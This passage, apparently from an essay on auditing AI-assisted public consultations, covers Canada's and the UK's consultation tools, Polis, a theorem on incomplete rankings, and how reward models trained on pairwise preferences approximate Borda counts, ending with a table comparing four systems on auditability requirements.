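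*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the researcher Chris Schmitz, who suggests limiting each citizen to one submission. This would give consultations something like a voter register, but people would have to prove who they are, which could discourage genuine responses.

The official summary of Canada's consultation on its AI strategy gives outsiders little to check. The government used models from four companies to sort about 64,600 responses. It says staff reviewed the work at several stages and that the system sorted at least 90% of responses correctly. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that the government did not explain how it measured success, publish its prompts or state how many people held each view.

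The government published 32 papers from its expert advisers. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) asked two AI tools to summarise them and concluded that the official summary had softened the experts' criticism. For example, some papers blamed slow government procurement and delayed funding decisions, but he found no acknowledgement of this in the official summary. AI summaries can differ without any of them being reliable, but anyone can check these against the papers. The government did not publish the survey responses, so nobody outside it can check how they were summarised.

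Official requirements remain unsettled. In its record, DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered", and says the team is working on them with lawyers. It also says there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. People can complain to the department running the consultation, but they would first have to find out that Consult had mislabelled their response.

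### When each person sees only a few options

Polis is an online platform where people submit short opinions and vote on one another's. The Taiwanese government used it to gauge views on ride-sharing apps before passing new legislation. Polis shows each person only some of the opinions because there can be too many to read. If organisers publish the votes, anyone can recount the support for each opinion. Polis also clusters people who vote alike, which outsiders could not repeat from vote totals alone.

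*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) studies what a platform can learn if each person ranks only a few of the options. For example, eight people might have opinions on three options, but the platform asks each person only about pairs.

| | First group of eight | Second group of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rankings, two people each | ABC, CBA, ACB, BCA | BAC, CAB, ACB, BCA |
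| Every pairwise result | 4 to 4 | 4 to 4 |
| First choices for A, B, C | 4, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 2 |

A is the most common first choice in the first group and B in the second, but every pairwise result is the same in both groups, so no number of questions about pairs could distinguish the groups.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a platform can't always identify the plurality winner, even if each person ranks all but one of the options and the platform learns exactly how the population would rank every such set. In the worst case, it can do no better than pick an option at random. The same is true of IRV. Borda scores, however, can be computed from the pairwise matrix alone.

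The theorem concerns rankings, so it doesn't prevent Polis from estimating how many people agree with a single opinion. Those estimates can still be biased if the people who see an opinion differ from those who don't.

### Training on people's preferences

The same theorem applies to reward models, because a developer can't always tell from people's choices between pairs of answers which answer most people would put first, however many choices it collects.

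A common method gives each answer a score and assumes that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. With the usual formula, if people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict exactly the number of wins each answer received. Because a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores rank the answers by their total wins, which is the Borda order.

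The answer that training scores highest can differ from the one a majority wants. Suppose 55 people rank three answers A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 10 rank them C, A, B. A is the first choice of 55% and beats B by 65 to 35 and C by 55 to 45. But B wins more comparisons in total, 125 to A's 120, because it beats C by 90 to 10. Training gives B the highest score and predicts that about 48% of people prefer A to B, although 65% do.

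If people instead compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A would get the highest score. The developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which pairs to show, even if the software records every answer correctly. An auditor would need to know how the developer chose the pairs, as well as what people answered.

Real training only approximates a Borda count, because people compare few of the millions of possible answers and the model has to generalise to the rest. The model's weights also don't contain a list of totals that an auditor could compare with the original choices.

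Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project have used public input to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Outsiders with the votes behind such a list could check which principles had support, but they would need separate tests to see whether the trained model follows them.

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts statements intended to win support across a group. Each participant can judge whether a statement reflects her own view, but not whether it reflects everyone else's. Researchers in generative social choice try to guarantee that a set of AI-written statements represents every large group of people with similar views. Their guarantees depend on a language model's ability to predict how much a person would agree with a statement and to write statements that a group would support. Auditors could test the predictions by asking randomly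 chosen participants to rate the statements.

### How four systems compare

Community Notes meets the requirements for open data and a stated rule far better than the consultation tools do, but an auditor can't check whether a note is "helpful" independently of the ratings. A person can check a consultation tool's label by reading the original responses, but outsiders rarely get the chance. A blank cell means that the published accounts cited above describe nothing that meets the requirement.

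| Requirement | Community Notes | Consult | Transport tool | Canada's AI consultation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals open to checking | Notes and ratings | | | Expert papers only |
| Commitment before sampling | | | | |
| Stated combining rule | Public code | Public code, then a count of themes | Majority vote of several models, then a count of themes | |
| Claim that could be wrong | Whether a note reaches the threshold | Order and frequency of themes | Share of responses with each theme | |
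| Random sample drawn by an outsider | Not needed to repeat the count | | | |
| Remedy with force | | | | |
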